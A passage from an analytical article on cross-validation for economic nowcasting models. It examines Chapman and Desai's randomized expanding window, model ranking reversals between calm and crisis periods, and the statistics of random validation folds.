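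Adding an earlier crisis to the validation period can also make the choice worse, as it would have for housing costs in 2020. A forecaster who validated on 2011–2019 would have chosen the adaptive autoregression, which was also the best model in 2020. Adding 2008–2010 would have changed the choice to LASSO, a linear regression whose penalty removes many predictors. In 2020, LASSO's squared error was 17 times that of the simple autoregression. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues explain that most of the machine-learning models were trained on data containing only one recession, in which housing costs and economic activity fell together, so they forecast another collapse in housing costs. The fall in 2020 was small.

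The pandemic sample has at most 11 months, so with 20 models and 12 series, some large changes in rank are bound to be due to luck. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues advise care in interpreting these results. But the explanation for the housing forecasts is specific enough that luck seems unlikely to be the only cause there.

### Reversals in Singapore and the United States

Attolico (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, nowcast Singapore's quarterly GDP growth from about 70 variables, choosing hyperparameters with an expanding training window. The nowcasts cover 26 quarters, from the start of 2017 to the middle of 2023. Three of the nine machine-learning methods had these mean squared errors:

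| Method | Before the pandemic | During the pandemic | After the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.395 | 26.038 | 2.042 |
| Elastic net | 0.599 | 3.582 | 2.189 |
| Principal component regression | 0.823 | 1.002 | 4.192 |

Principal component regression compresses the predictors into a few combined series and uses those to predict growth. Its squared error was about twice LASSO's before the pandemic and about one twenty-sixth of LASSO's during the pandemic.

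Putting the first two columns into the formula gives p* for each pair. Of these three methods, LASSO is best if less than about 0.9 percent of quarters are in crisis, the elastic net is best between about 0.9 and 8 percent, and principal component regression is best above that. A fully calm validation period would therefore have favored LASSO, but one pandemic quarter in ten would have been enough to change the choice to principal component regression.

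Judging from the averages, four of the 26 quarters (15 percent) belong to the pandemic period, so the formula would select principal component regression for the whole period. But the elastic net did better, with a mean squared error of 1.669 against 2.146, because principal component regression did so badly after the pandemic. The formula has only two states, so it cannot account for the recovery, which was neither a crisis nor a return to the conditions of 2017–2019.

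The pandemic period also covers only four quarters. LASSO's average absolute error over those quarters was 3.19 and its RMSE was 5.10, which is possible only if one quarter produced more than 60 percent of its total squared error. Its poor result therefore comes largely from one very bad nowcast.

Billakanti and Shin (2025), in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, cover a longer period, 1990 to 2024, which includes four recessions. They forecast the probability of a U.S. recession three months ahead. Their model converts each predictor into a yes-or-no flag for unusual weakness and feeds the flags into a logistic regression, a standard model for probabilities. They compare it with XGBoost, which uses the original values.

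| Mean squared error of the probability | Model with flags | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| In recessions | 0.222 | 0.513 |
| In expansions | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| All months | 0.049 | 0.062 |

XGBoost had half the error of the model with flags in expansions because its predicted recession probabilities were low. Those low probabilities also made it much worse in recessions. The two models would have had equal average error if recessions had made up 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.291), or about 5 percent, of the months. Recessions made up about 9 percent, so the model with flags did better overall. Validation on a long expansion such as the 2010s would have picked XGBoost.

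This is probably the best evidence of a reversal, because it covers 36 recession months across four recessions. It does not show how a tuned XGBoost would have performed, since Billakanti and Shin mostly used the software's default settings.

Other reversals are smaller. *Risk in a Data-Rich Model* (2026) compares two ways of forecasting the whole range of possible outcomes: a factor model, which summarizes many series in a few common movements, and quantile regression, which estimates chosen points of the range directly. For the risk of low growth in industrial production 12 months ahead, the factor model scored 3 percent worse than quantile regression in the 2007–2009 crisis and 20 percent better in the following decade. Three months ahead, the ranking did not reverse, and the factor model scored better in both periods, by 9 and 13 percent.

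### When a calm validation period does no harm

If one model is better in both calm and crisis months, it is the right choice whatever the share of crisis months. Validation on a calm period will then tend to select it.

In their Canadian nowcasts, Chapman and Desai compared gradient boosting on payments data with a linear regression that had no payments data. The RMSE for GDP was 16 percent lower with gradient boosting before the pandemic and 34 percent lower during it. A forecaster choosing between only these two models would have picked gradient boosting in either period. Choosing among many configurations of gradient boosting is harder, because their errors in calm months may be much closer together.

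*Words Matter* (2025) reports another stable ranking of models that forecast downside risks to the economy. During the recessions of 2001, 2008–2009 and 2020, a model based on the sentiment of corporate texts still had a lower loss than one based on financial conditions (13.0 against 14.7), though the difference was not statistically significant.

Sometimes the best model stays the same across periods while the ranking below it changes. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) compares six models of Canadian inflation in three periods: the last months of 2020, the rise in inflation that followed, and the later fall. For forecasts one month ahead, ARIMA, a standard model that uses only a series' own past, had the lowest RMSE in all three. A vector autoregression, which also uses past unemployment, came last in the first period and second in the next. This change would not matter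 to a forecaster who only wanted the best model. But the forecasts begin in September 2020, so the first period has at most four months, and the comparison includes no calm period before the pandemic.

### Paying for a crisis that does not come

A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake and choose a model for a crisis that never happens. If the validation period contains a crisis and the following 24 months are all calm, the forecaster will choose model B and get an RMSE of 1.6 instead of 1.0. Something similar could have happened in Singapore, where principal component regression was the best of Attolico's nine machine-learning methods during the pandemic and the worst afterward.

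With the invented models, wrongly choosing B for 24 calm months raises the mean squared error by 1.56, while wrongly choosing A for a period with ten crisis months raises it by about 20, or 13 times as much.

The forecaster can't know the crisis share of the next two years but can use its expected value, because expected squared error is linear in p. Suppose the next 24 months will contain either ten crisis months or none. B is then the better choice if the chance of a crisis is above about 7 percent. If that chance is 10 percent, the forecaster should choose B even though A will do better nine times out of ten.

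## How validation points are drawn at random from earlier periods

A forecaster can see that model B is better in a crisis only if the validation data include crisis months. The Canadian record has about a year of them, and splitting the data into five consecutive blocks puts them all in the first. Chapman and Desai use a method they call a randomized expanding window. They draw validation months at random from a validation pool, a long stretch of earlier months that includes the crisis, so most sets of validation months contain a few crisis months.

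### The procedure

Chapman and Desai set out the full algorithm in an appendix. With their settings, it runs as follows:

1. Set aside January 2019 to December 2020 as test data. This leaves 166 months.
2. List the configurations to compare.
3. Choose the first and last months of the validation pool. Here they are October 2008 and December 2018, so the pool has 123 months.
4. Draw 24 months at random from the pool. These are the validation points of one fold.
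5. For each configuration and each drawn month, fit the configuration to all the months before the drawn month and predict that month. Then compute the configuration's RMSE over the 24 predictions.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with new draws until there are five folds.
7. Average each configuration's five RMSEs and choose the configuration with the lowest average.
8. Run the chosen configuration through the test data with the standard expanding window, refitting it every month.

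In the notation used earlier, March 2005 is period 1 and the pool is the set {44, 45, …, 166}. Each Vₖ is now a random subset of 24 periods from that set. The training set for period t is still {1, 2, …, t − 1}, and the formulas for RMSEₖ(c) and S(c) stay the same. The method therefore differs from the standard expanding window only in how it groups the validation months into folds.

Suppose a draw includes December 2008, May 2011 and August 2017. The forecaster predicts December 2008 from 45 months of data, May 2011 from 74 and August 2017 from 149, so the window still expands, but by uneven amounts.

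Each fold has 24 points because the test period has 24 months. Five folds of 24 need 120 predictions per configuration, the same number as the five consecutive blocks, so the method takes no more computation. Chapman and Desai say five to ten folds is typical.

Step 5 has to apply the same draw to every configuration. With separate draws, the winner might simply be the configuration that drew the fewest crisis months. In the earlier example, model A was wrong by 1 percentage point in calm months and by 10 in crisis months, while model B was wrong by 1.6 and 7. If A drew a fold with no crisis months and B drew one with five, A would have an RMSE of 1.0 and B an RMSE of 3.5.

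### Random dates, earlier training data

The method sounds like the shuffled k-fold that Chapman and Desai reject, since both pick validation months at random. The difference is in the training data. If October 2008 is a validation month, shuffled 5-fold cross-validation trains on about 133 other months, most of them later and probably including November 2008. The randomized expanding window trains on the 43 months before October 2008 and nothing else. No model uses data from after the month it predicts, so the kind of leakage that Li measured, from neighboring points on the far side of the validation point, can't occur. (The publication delay discussed earlier is a separate problem, and drawing months at random does nothing about it.)

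A month drawn for validation can still be used as training data for a later one. If January 2010 and June 2015 are in the same fold, the training data for June 2015 includes January 2010. This is legitimate because a forecaster in June 2015 would have had the figures for January 2010. The standard expanding window also adds earlier validation months to the training data.

Chapman and Desai describe their approach as similar to one in Kuhn and Johnson's statistics textbook, *Applied Predictive Modeling* (2013). They don't name a specific method, but the closest match in the book is repeated training/test splits, also known as Monte Carlo cross-validation. The modeler randomly splits the data into a large part for fitting and a small part for prediction, records the error, and repeats this with a new split. Unlike k-fold cross-validation, this method may hold out an observation several times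 or never.

In repeated random splitting, the modeler chooses the size of the split and the number of repetitions. Kuhn and Johnson suggest fitting on about 75 to 80 percent of the data. They consider 25 repetitions adequate for a rough estimate of performance and recommend 50 to 200 for a stable one. Chapman and Desai also make repeated random draws, but the date of each validation point determines its training set, so there is no split percentage to choose.

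| Scheme | Choice of validation months | Training data for each prediction | Can a month be in two folds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled k-fold | Random | All months outside the fold, earlier or later | No |
| Repeated random splits | Random | All months outside the fold, earlier or later | Yes |
| Standard expanding window | In time order | All earlier months | No |
| Randomized expanding window | Random | All earlier months | Yes |

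In section *3.4 Resampling* of a later book, Kuhn and Johnson present Monte Carlo cross-validation as a general method and a moving forecast origin as the method for data with a strong time component, because random splits may disrupt a model's ability to estimate seasonal and other trends over time. They list the absence of randomness as one of the features that distinguish the moving origin. The randomized expanding window combines the two methods, which is possible because the harm to trend estimates comes from gaps in the training data and not from the choice of dates to score.

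Drawing validation dates at random works less well after a persistent shift, when recent months are the best validation data. Every month in the pool has the same chance of being drawn, about 20 percent, so a typical fold has fewer than five points from the latest 24 months. *Applied Predictive Modeling* mentions spam filters as a case where random splitting may be wrong, because catching the newest spamming techniques is more important than catching old ones.

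### What one draw contains

In slides for a June 2021 conference, Chapman and Desai listed as an advantage that each validation set has a distribution similar to that of the test set. The published paper calls the distributions only "somewhat similar" and says that a random validation set typically contains a few points from the 2008 crisis.

Suppose 12 of the pool's 123 months are crisis months, say October 2008 to September 2009, and a fold can't contain the same month twice. The probability that a fold of 24 months contains exactly j crisis months is then

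P(j) = C(12, j) × C(111, 24 − j) / C(123, 24)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. The table gives these probabilities, together with the RMSE that models A and B would have on such a fold.

| Crisis months in the fold | Probability | RMSE of A | RMSE of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 21% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 30% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 24% | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 13% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
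| 5 or more | 6% | 4.7 or more | 3.5 or more |

A random fold contains an average of 24 × 12 / 123, or 2.3, crisis months. That is about 10 percent of the fold, compared with 42 percent of the test period, where ten of the 24 months fall in the pandemic. The chance that a random fold contains ten or more crisis months is less than one in a million. "Somewhat similar" is therefore fair if it means that both distributions have a tail of very low growth, but the tail is much thinner in the validation data.

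About 6 percent of folds contain no crisis month, so the chance that at least one of five folds misses the crisis is 1 − 0.936⁵, or 28 percent. With ten folds the chance is 49 percent, although each fold then counts for less in the average. Chapman and Desai write that the distribution of the random validation sets remains similar across folds. It is more stable than with consecutive blocks, but a random draw can easily give a fold one crisis month or four, and model A's RMSE is almost twice as high with four.

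These figures depend on how many months count as a crisis, and 12 is only a reasonable guess because year-over-year growth has no sharp boundary between crisis and recovery. With eight crisis months, 17 percent of folds would miss the crisis, and the chance that at least one of five folds misses it would be 60 percent. With 18 crisis months, the figures would be 1 and 7 percent.

The average crisis share in the validation data matters more than the occasional fold without a crisis, because random drawing can't raise that average above the share in the pool. For models A and B, whose break-even share p* is about 3 percent, a 10 percent share is more than enough to favor the right model. But if p* is between 10 and 42 percent, validation data with a 10 percent crisis share will, over many draws, favor the model that is better in calm months, even though the other model has the lower expected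 error in a test period with a 42 percent share. This holds at least if the forecaster compares average squared errors.

The share of crisis months depends partly on the pool's dates. Chapman and Desai start their pool in October 2008 so that most folds include some crisis months without requiring a large number of validation points. Starting a year earlier would add 12 mostly calm months and reduce the share to about 9 percent. Ending the pool earlier would raise the share, but reaching 42 percent would require a pool of only 29 months, from October 2008 to February 2011. Any two 24-month folds would then overlap by at least 19 months, and the validation data would include nothing from March 2011 to the end of 2018.

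### What the drawing changes

The five consecutive blocks also contain all 12 crisis months out of 120 months in total, a share of 10 percent. The random folds have the same share on average, so any benefit of random drawing must come from something other than adding crisis months.

Drawing validation points at random changes how the crisis months are spread over the folds, which matters because Chapman and Desai average the folds' RMSEs. Dropping the last three months of the pool makes the comparison between the two schemes fair, because both then use the same 120 months.

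With consecutive blocks, the first block has 12 crisis months and 12 calm ones. Model A's mean squared error there is (12 × 100 + 12 × 1) / 24 = 50.5, which gives an RMSE of 7.11. In the other four blocks its RMSE is 1, so its score is (7.11 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 2.22. Model B has an RMSE of 5.08 in the first block and 1.6 in the others, for a score of 2.30, so the forecaster picks A.

With random folds, the expected score is the average of the RMSEs for each possible number of crisis months in a fold, weighted by the probability of that number. If 12 of the 120 months in the pool are crisis months, the expected score is 3.18 for A and 2.64 for B, so the forecaster now picks B.

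A third option is to skip the folds, average the squared errors over all 120 months, and then take one square root. This gives √10.9 = 3.30 for A and √7.2 = 2.68 for B.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average RMSE over five consecutive blocks | 2.22 | 2.30 | A |
| Average RMSE over random folds (expected) | 3.18 | 2.64 | B |
| One RMSE over all 120 months | 3.30 | 2.68 | B |

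All three rows contain the same errors, grouped differently. The first crisis month in an otherwise calm fold raises A's RMSE from 1.0 to 2.3, while the twelfth raises it only from 6.8 to 7.1. Most crisis months therefore have very little influence on the score when they are all in one block. Spreading them out gives each one more influence, which hurts A more than B because A's crisis errors are larger.

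The random method is also reliable for these two models. A has the lower RMSE only on folds with no crisis months, and randomly drawn folds of this kind rarely outweigh the others. The method would select B more than 99 percent of the time with five random folds.

But the last row of the table weakens the case for random draws. A single RMSE over all the months picks B every time without them. So does averaging the mean squared errors of the five consecutive blocks, which is equivalent when the blocks are of equal length. In this example, then, the consecutive blocks fail because of the square root inside each fold, which a forecaster could fix by changing one line of code, and not because of the time order.

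For a given configuration, June 2015 has the same training set whichever fold it lands in. Its prediction and error are therefore the same too, apart from any randomness in fitting, so the pool is in effect a list of errors. The standard expanding window uses each error once, while the randomized version samples from the list, using some errors several times and others not at all. A later section discusses what this repetition means for overfitting.

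Drawing validation points at random adds noise that averaging over the whole pool would avoid. With consecutive blocks, 12 of the 120 validation points are always crisis months. With five random folds from the full pool, the number averages 11.7 but falls outside 9 to 14 about 30 percent of the time. The draw alone would typically move Model A's score about 0.4 from its expected value. With 50 folds, the low end of Kuhn and Johnson's range for stable estimates, the typical difference would be about 0.13. As the number of folds grows, the noise shrinks toward zero and the score approaches a weighted average of the errors in the pool, with fixed weights.

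The table also shows that validation scores from the two schemes aren't comparable. Model A scores 2.22 under one and 3.18 under the other, even though its predictions are the same.

Random folds are also more alike than consecutive blocks in how much training data they use. The training sets average about 54 months in the first consecutive block and about 150 in the fifth. In a random fold, the average is usually close to the pool average of 104 months. This makes comparisons between folds more meaningful, because a high RMSE in one fold no longer reflects a shortage of training data throughout that fold. However, the average RMSE over all the folds hardly changes, so the early predictions still count against flexible configurations.

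### Spreading the crisis months without chance

Random drawing seems an odd way to get crisis months into every fold, because it leaves the result to chance. An alternative is to assign every fifth month to the same fold. The first fold then contains October 2008, March 2009, August 2009 and so on, and the second starts in November 2008. With 120 months, this gives five folds of 24 months each, and every month is used exactly once. Each fold gets two or three of the 12 consecutive crisis months. Models A and B then score 3.29 and 2.68, almost the same as with a single RMSE over all the months.

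Regular spacing of this kind is already used in time-series validation. *3.4 Resampling* gives an example with daily data on Chicago trains from 2001 to 2016. Moving the forecast origin one day at a time would produce far too many validation sets, so the origin moves two weeks at a time. The purpose there is to save computation, but the dates are evenly spaced in the same way.

Another option is stratified sampling, or drawing at random within groups. Kuhn and Johnson recommend it when one class of outcome is rare, because a simple random sample may give the training and test sets quite different proportions of that class. For a numerical outcome, they suggest dividing the values into groups, such as low, medium and high, and drawing from each. A forecaster could divide the pool by GDP growth and require two low-growth months and 22 others in every fold. Every fold would then include part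 of the crisis, and the forecaster could still draw many different folds.

Stratified sampling can also raise a fold's crisis share above the pool's, but the supply of crisis months limits how far. Matching the test period would take ten crisis months per fold, and the pool has only 12. Any two folds would have at least eight crisis months in common, so all five folds would contain nearly the same crisis data.

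Chapman and Desai don't compare their method with any of these alternatives. Random drawing removes the limit on the number of validation sets, which was one of their reasons for using it. But the pool still has 123 months and one crisis, no matter how many folds the forecaster draws.

### A record with one crisis

As long as models train only on earlier data, random folds have the same limitation as consecutive blocks. Validation measures how a configuration handles its first crisis, but the forecaster wants to know how it will handle its second.

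The difference can reverse the choice of model. Suppose A is a flexible model that learns a lot from a crisis. Its error in crisis months is 10 points in its first crisis, but only 6 once its training data include an earlier one. B is more rigid, and its error is 7 both times. In a test period with ten crisis months out of 24, A's RMSE would be 3.9 and B's would be 4.7. A is now better in both calm and crisis months. Yet B would still have the lower error on random folds drawn from 2008 to 2018, because all of A's crisis errors in the pool come from its first crisis. Choosing by a single RMSE over all the months would lead to the same mistake.

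The minimum group size of a decision tree shows how this might happen. Suppose one configuration requires at least five training months in each final group and another requires at least 20. In October 2008, neither can form a group of crisis months because the training data contain none. The first can do so only from March 2009, when five crisis months are available for training. Validation could therefore reveal the advantage of smaller groups in only seven of the 12 crisis months, from March to September 2009. An average fold contains 1.4 of these seven months, and 21 percent of folds contain none. By March 2020, the first configuration can use all 12 crisis months to form such groups, but the second still has to mix them with at least eight calm months.

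The last months of the 2008 crisis offer some evidence about learning, because the model that predicts September 2009 has already trained on 11 crisis months. But those months belong to the same crisis, with the same causes, and the most recent are only a few weeks old. Predicting the end of a recession from its beginning is a different task from recognizing a new recession after ten years of growth.

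The choice of payment series has the same problem. Chapman and Desai rank the series again as the window expands, so "the best five series" can mean one set in October 2008 and another in March 2020. The first set is based on correlations in 43 calm months. A configuration with five series might do badly in late 2008 because the wrong five were chosen from calm data, and this would count against it even if the right five were obvious by 2020.

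To test whether a model has learned from one crisis how to predict the next, the forecaster needs one crisis in the training data and a later one in the validation data, both before the test period starts. A record with n crises before the test period therefore allows n − 1 such tests. The Canadian payments data have only one crisis before the test period, so the forecaster can't run this test on them.

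Ignoring time order would not help. With shuffled k-fold, a model predicting October 2008 would train on the crisis months around it, so it would again be interpolating within a single crisis. Holding out the whole crisis and training on everything else, including the years after it, would leave the model no crisis to learn from.

Validating on a single crisis may still favor a configuration that suits the next one. According to Chapman and Desai, payments by check and other paper instruments fell and recovered along with GDP in both the 2008 and 2020 crises, as did debit-card payments with retail sales and payments between companies with wholesale sales. If a configuration did well in 2008 by relying on these series, there would have been good reason to rely on them again in 2020.

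Other series behaved differently in the second crisis. In a December 2022 conference version of the paper, Chapman and Desai suggest that this may reflect differences between the crises. They describe 2008 as a severe worldwide economic crisis, consistent with a fall in payments, and associate the pandemic with a rebalancing of portfolios that increased several payment flows. The value of one class of large payments rose dramatically at the start of the pandemic because of the Bank of Canada's asset purchases. Paper payments and automated transfers had both fallen with the economy in 2008, so a forecaster tuning a model in December 2018 could not have used that crisis to tell the reliable series from the unreliable ones.

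## What the Canadian nowcasting study found

Most of Chapman and Desai's results are about payments data and machine learning. Only two figures in their paper compare the randomized expanding window with the standard one, and neither comes with a table.

### The design

Chapman and Desai nowcast monthly Canadian GDP, retail sales and wholesale sales. They have to rely on the previous month's payments at the first of the three estimation dates, but at the middle and last dates they use payments from the month they are estimating.

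The benchmark is a linear regression on the other economic indicators and the latest published figure for the target, without payments data. The second model, a dynamic factor model with two factors, adds the payments series. Chapman and Desai then try five machine-learning methods with payments data: elastic net, support vector regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network. They cross-validate only these five, and fit the benchmark and the factor model directly to the training data.

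The table gives the RMSE on the 24 test months, in percentage points of year-over-year growth:

| Target and date of estimate | Benchmark | Factor model | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, first date | 4.58 | 3.95 | 3.70 |
| GDP, middle date | 3.97 | 2.98 | 2.43 |
| GDP, last date | 2.84 | 2.63 | 2.18 |
| Retail sales, first date | 7.88 | 7.40 | 7.38 |
| Retail sales, middle date | 8.47 | 6.36 | 5.44 |
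| Retail sales, last date | 7.60 | 6.15 | 5.55 |
| Wholesale sales, first date | 6.34 | 5.81 | 5.74 |
| Wholesale sales, middle date | 7.17 | 6.18 | 4.28 |
| Wholesale sales, last date | 6.24 | 5.76 | 4.72 |

Gradient boosting beats the benchmark in every row. Its lead is largest at the middle date, when the month's payments are known but the official figures for that month won't be published for weeks. Its RMSE at that date is lower than the benchmark's by 39 percent for GDP, 36 percent for retail sales and about 40 percent for wholesale sales. Chapman and Desai conclude that payments data help mainly because they arrive early.

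Part of that lead in retail and wholesale sales comes from the benchmark getting worse. The benchmark's retail error rises from 7.88 to 8.47 between the first and middle dates, even though it has newer data by then. Gradient boosting's retail gain at the middle date would be 31 percent if measured against the benchmark's first-date error.

The middle-date gains over the benchmark are statistically significant at the 10 percent level on the Diebold-Mariano test, a standard test of whether two sets of forecasts differ in accuracy. Chapman and Desai acknowledge that this test performs poorly in small samples, and theirs has only 24 months.

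### Differences between the methods

The other machine-learning methods had mixed results. This table shows each method's test RMSE at the middle date divided by that of the factor model, so a number below 1 means the method did better:

| Method | GDP | Retail sales | Wholesale sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Support vector regression | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.14 |
| Random forest | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.82 |
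| Gradient boosting | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.51 |

Gradient boosting was the most consistent method, but the neural network was much better for wholesale sales. Support vector regression did worse than the factor model every time, even though Chapman and Desai tuned it with the same randomized validation as the rest. The validation scheme may help in choosing settings, but it didn't make up for an unsuitable method.

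Trees with a single split may help explain why gradient boosting performed better than the random forest. Unlike a random forest, gradient boosting can predict a fall deeper than any in its training data, because the effects of its trees add up when several predictors are very low at once. But a model built from single-split trees treats each predictor separately, so the configuration chosen for GDP at the middle date can't represent interactions between predictors, which Chapman and Desai suggest are one source of machine learning's advantage. It can still represent a curved response to each predictor.

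### Calm months and pandemic months

Chapman and Desai also report gradient boosting's gains over the benchmark separately for the months before and during the pandemic, again at the middle date:

| Target | Before the pandemic | During the pandemic | All 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 16% | 34% | 39% |
| Retail sales | 14% | 35% | 36% |
| Wholesale sales | 27% | 37% | 41% |

These columns can't come from the same predictions on the same 24 months, because all three overall gains are larger than the gains in either part of the period. If a model's RMSE is 16 percent lower in one part and 34 percent lower in the rest, the reduction over the whole period must lie between 16 and 34 percent.

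One possible reason is that Chapman and Desai fitted or tuned the models again for the split. Another, which seems less likely, is that the text ends the pandemic period in October 2020, while the notes to the table end it in December. If leaving out November and December were the reason, the benchmark would have had to miss GDP growth by about 5 points or more in those two months, with gradient boosting almost exactly right. The gains may well have been larger in the pandemic, but the exact percentages deserve some caution.

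An earlier study by Chapman and Desai gives the pattern some support. Their nowcasts, which used only retail payments, had an RMSE roughly 15 to 45 percent below a benchmark's during the 2008 crisis and were much closer to the official estimates during the pandemic.

Chapman and Desai also use Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the predictors, to measure what influences the GDP model. Payments by check and other paper instruments had the most influence, moving the growth estimate by 0.6 points on average. The latest published GDP figure came second over the whole period but lost its predictive power in the pandemic. When paper payments grew at ordinary rates, their contribution was small and roughly proportional to their growth. It became large and asymmetric when they rose or fell by about 10 percent or more. Validation on calm months would rarely test the model's response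 to changes that large. However, Chapman and Desai trained the model for this analysis on data up to December 2020, so the analysis describes how the model fits the pandemic in hindsight.

### How much of the gain could come from validation

The 39 percent gain for GDP combines new data, a new type of model and tuning. The factor model, which needed no cross-validation, lowered the RMSE from 3.97 to 2.98, almost two-thirds of the total improvement. It differs from the benchmark in both data and form, so its gain also combines the effects of the two.

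Gradient boosting accounts for the remaining drop, from 2.98 to 2.43. None of the tables compares this result with the test error of gradient boosting tuned on the standard expanding window, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to randomized validation.

### The 10–15 percent figure

In one sentence of the introduction, Chapman and Desai report that the "average RMSE across k-folds is 10–15% smaller" with the randomized expanding window than with the traditional one. This is the paper's best-known evidence for the method, and they present it as improved model performance.

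The figure is probably a validation score, because test data have no folds and the appendix uses almost the same phrase for the average validation RMSE over the folds, which is the score used to select the configuration. If so, it provides very little evidence about which scheme chooses better. The two schemes use different sets of months for scoring, and a score can fall simply because the months are easier to forecast. For example, the invented model A from earlier has an RMSE of 3.3 over a pool with 12 crisis months and 1.0 without them, but the lower score is a worse guide to how the model would perform in a crisis.

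It is also surprising that the randomized score was lower. As the previous section showed, spreading crisis months over the folds tends to raise the average RMSE of a fixed model. Letting each scheme choose its own configuration doesn't change this. Let r be the configuration chosen with random folds and b the one chosen with consecutive blocks. If both schemes draw on the same months, then, apart from luck in the draw,

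S_random(r) ≥ S_blocks(r) ≥ S_blocks(b)

The first inequality follows from the averaging effect. The second holds because b has the lowest score on the blocks. The winning score should therefore be at least as high with random folds as with blocks.

Chance in the random draw could reverse this, but probably not by 10 to 15 percent. For both model A and model B, five random folds would score at least 10 percent below the consecutive blocks less than 1 percent of the time. Real models may behave differently, especially if their errors in a crisis are not much larger than in calm months. But in that case the two schemes should give similar scores, which would not explain the gap.

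More likely, the schemes differed in some other way. Chapman and Desai don't give the dates of the standard folds. If those folds began before October 2008, their first models had even less training data, which could have raised the standard score. Chapman and Desai also don't specify which targets, dates and methods the 10–15 percent covers, or whether it comes from one set of random draws or many.

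### What changed between versions

Desai (2021) presented the method at a conference in June 2021 and listed its advantages and drawbacks. The Bank of Canada published the study as a working paper in 2022, and its summary mentions overfitting but gives no figure for the validation scheme. The 10–15 percent sentence appears in the September 2022 text, and Chapman and Desai repeated it unchanged in the conference version that December.

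The November 2023 journal version repeats the sentence word for word. Its results section adds the more relevant claim that models selected by the randomized scheme "perform slightly better (3 to 12%)" than those selected by the standard scheme in nowcasting GDP, retail sales and wholesale sales. Since the surrounding paragraphs discuss test errors, Chapman and Desai probably mean test error here too. If so, this is the right kind of comparison, because both schemes' models are tested on the same months.

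It is still weak evidence. The journal version doesn't report separate results for calm and pandemic months, or how many sets of random draws the range is based on. With 24 test months, one month can produce a difference of this size. If a model with a test RMSE of 2.43 missed April 2020 by 9 points, and another configuration missed it by 9.5 points but had the same errors in every other month, the first would look about 3 percent better. If the other missed by 11 points, the first would look about 12 percent better.

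The paper's own numbers vary by as much. A separate table compares errors against revised GDP figures with errors against first releases. Its column for revised figures describes the same method, training period and test period as the main results, but the numbers differ:

| Date of GDP estimate | RMSE in main results | RMSE in the separate table | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.70 | 3.73 | 1% |
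| Middle | 2.43 | 2.61 | 7% |
| Last | 2.18 | 2.66 | 22% |

Chapman and Desai don't explain the gap. They may have changed a setting, or tuned the models again on new random draws. If new draws were the cause, random variation between draws would matter about as much as the choice between the two schemes.

The case for payments data doesn't depend on the answer. If the full 3 to 12 percent applied to GDP at the middle date, gradient boosting tuned the standard way would have had an RMSE of about 2.5 to 2.8, still lower than the factor model's and at least 30 percent below the benchmark's.

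### The missing comparison

A proper test would hold everything fixed except the validation scheme:

1. Use the same models, the same list of configurations and the same pool of validation months for both schemes.
2. Choose a configuration with the standard blocks, and choose again with random folds for each of, say, 1,000 random seeds.
3. Run every chosen configuration on the test data.
4. Compare the test errors separately for the 14 months before the pandemic and the ten months in it, and report how much they vary across seeds.

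A third scheme, a single RMSE over the whole pool, would be worth adding. In the earlier example, that fixed the problem with consecutive blocks without random drawing. If it did as well as the random folds here, the benefit would come from how the forecaster averages the errors.

The test would take little computation because the forecaster has to compute each configuration's error for each month only once. With 64 configurations, that means 7,872 fits for the 123 pool months and 1,536 for the 24 test months. Each new seed then only requires looking up errors and averaging them.

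Chapman and Desai would have to run this comparison on the Canadian data themselves, because the payments data are proprietary. Other researchers could run it on public economic series, preferably with several recessions. Running a thousand seeds would show how much the choice depends on the random draw, but every seed would be evaluated on the same ten pandemic months.

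## Overfitting and hidden bias in random validation sampling

Chapman and Desai warn that their random sampling may put some months into the validation sets several times and leave others out, which "could lead to overfitting if too many validation sets are sampled". Selection overfitting means choosing a configuration because it happened to suit the validation points, not because it predicts better. Drawing more sets makes this less likely when the forecaster scores a fixed list of configurations, and is dangerous only if the forecaster reacts to the results. The method also has two larger weaknesses: the pool contains a single crisis, and Chapman and Desai chose it knowing that the test period contained another.

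### Repeated and unused months

Each of the pool's 123 months has a 24/123 chance, about 20 percent, of entering a given fold. Two folds therefore share 24 × 24/123 = 4.7 months on average. After k folds, the expected number of months that have never been in a fold is 123 × (99/123)ᵏ, which is about 42 for five folds and 14 for ten. With five folds, the months divide up like this on average:

| Times a month is drawn | Number of months |
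|---|---|
| Never | 41.5 |
| Once | 50.4 |
| Twice | 24.4 |
| Three times | 5.9 |
| Four or five times | 0.8 |

The 120 validation points thus come from only about 81 different months. If 12 of the pool's months are crisis months, about four of them never appear and about three appear at least twice. A configuration that predicted March 2009 well by chance could benefit if the draw included that month three times. More folds make the months' representation more even, but the expected number of unused months doesn't fall below one until there are 23 folds.

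### Why more folds reduce the noise

Take one configuration, and let S² be the variance of its squared errors over the N months of the pool. The mean squared error of a fold of n different months varies from draw to draw with variance (S²/n)(1 − n/N). The second factor reflects drawing without replacement: a fold that contained the whole pool would leave nothing to chance. Averaging over k independent folds divides the variance by k:

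variance due to drawing = (S² / nk) × (1 − n/N)

As k grows, this goes to zero and the score approaches the average over the whole pool. A forecaster who draws a thousand folds will almost always choose the same configuration as one who scores every month once. The choice may still be overfitted to the pool, but no more so than if the forecaster had never drawn anything. (Averaging the folds' RMSEs leads to a somewhat different limit, as an earlier section explained, but the noise shrinks in the same way.)

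Results from machine learning on data without a time order also support this. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalyzed 14,400 tuning runs on such data, each of which tried 500 configurations. They looked for runs in which the final choice had a higher test error than a configuration that had the best validation score earlier in the search. Using five random validation sets instead of one lowered the odds of this by about 23 percent, and repeating 5-fold cross-validation five times lowered them by about 38 percent.

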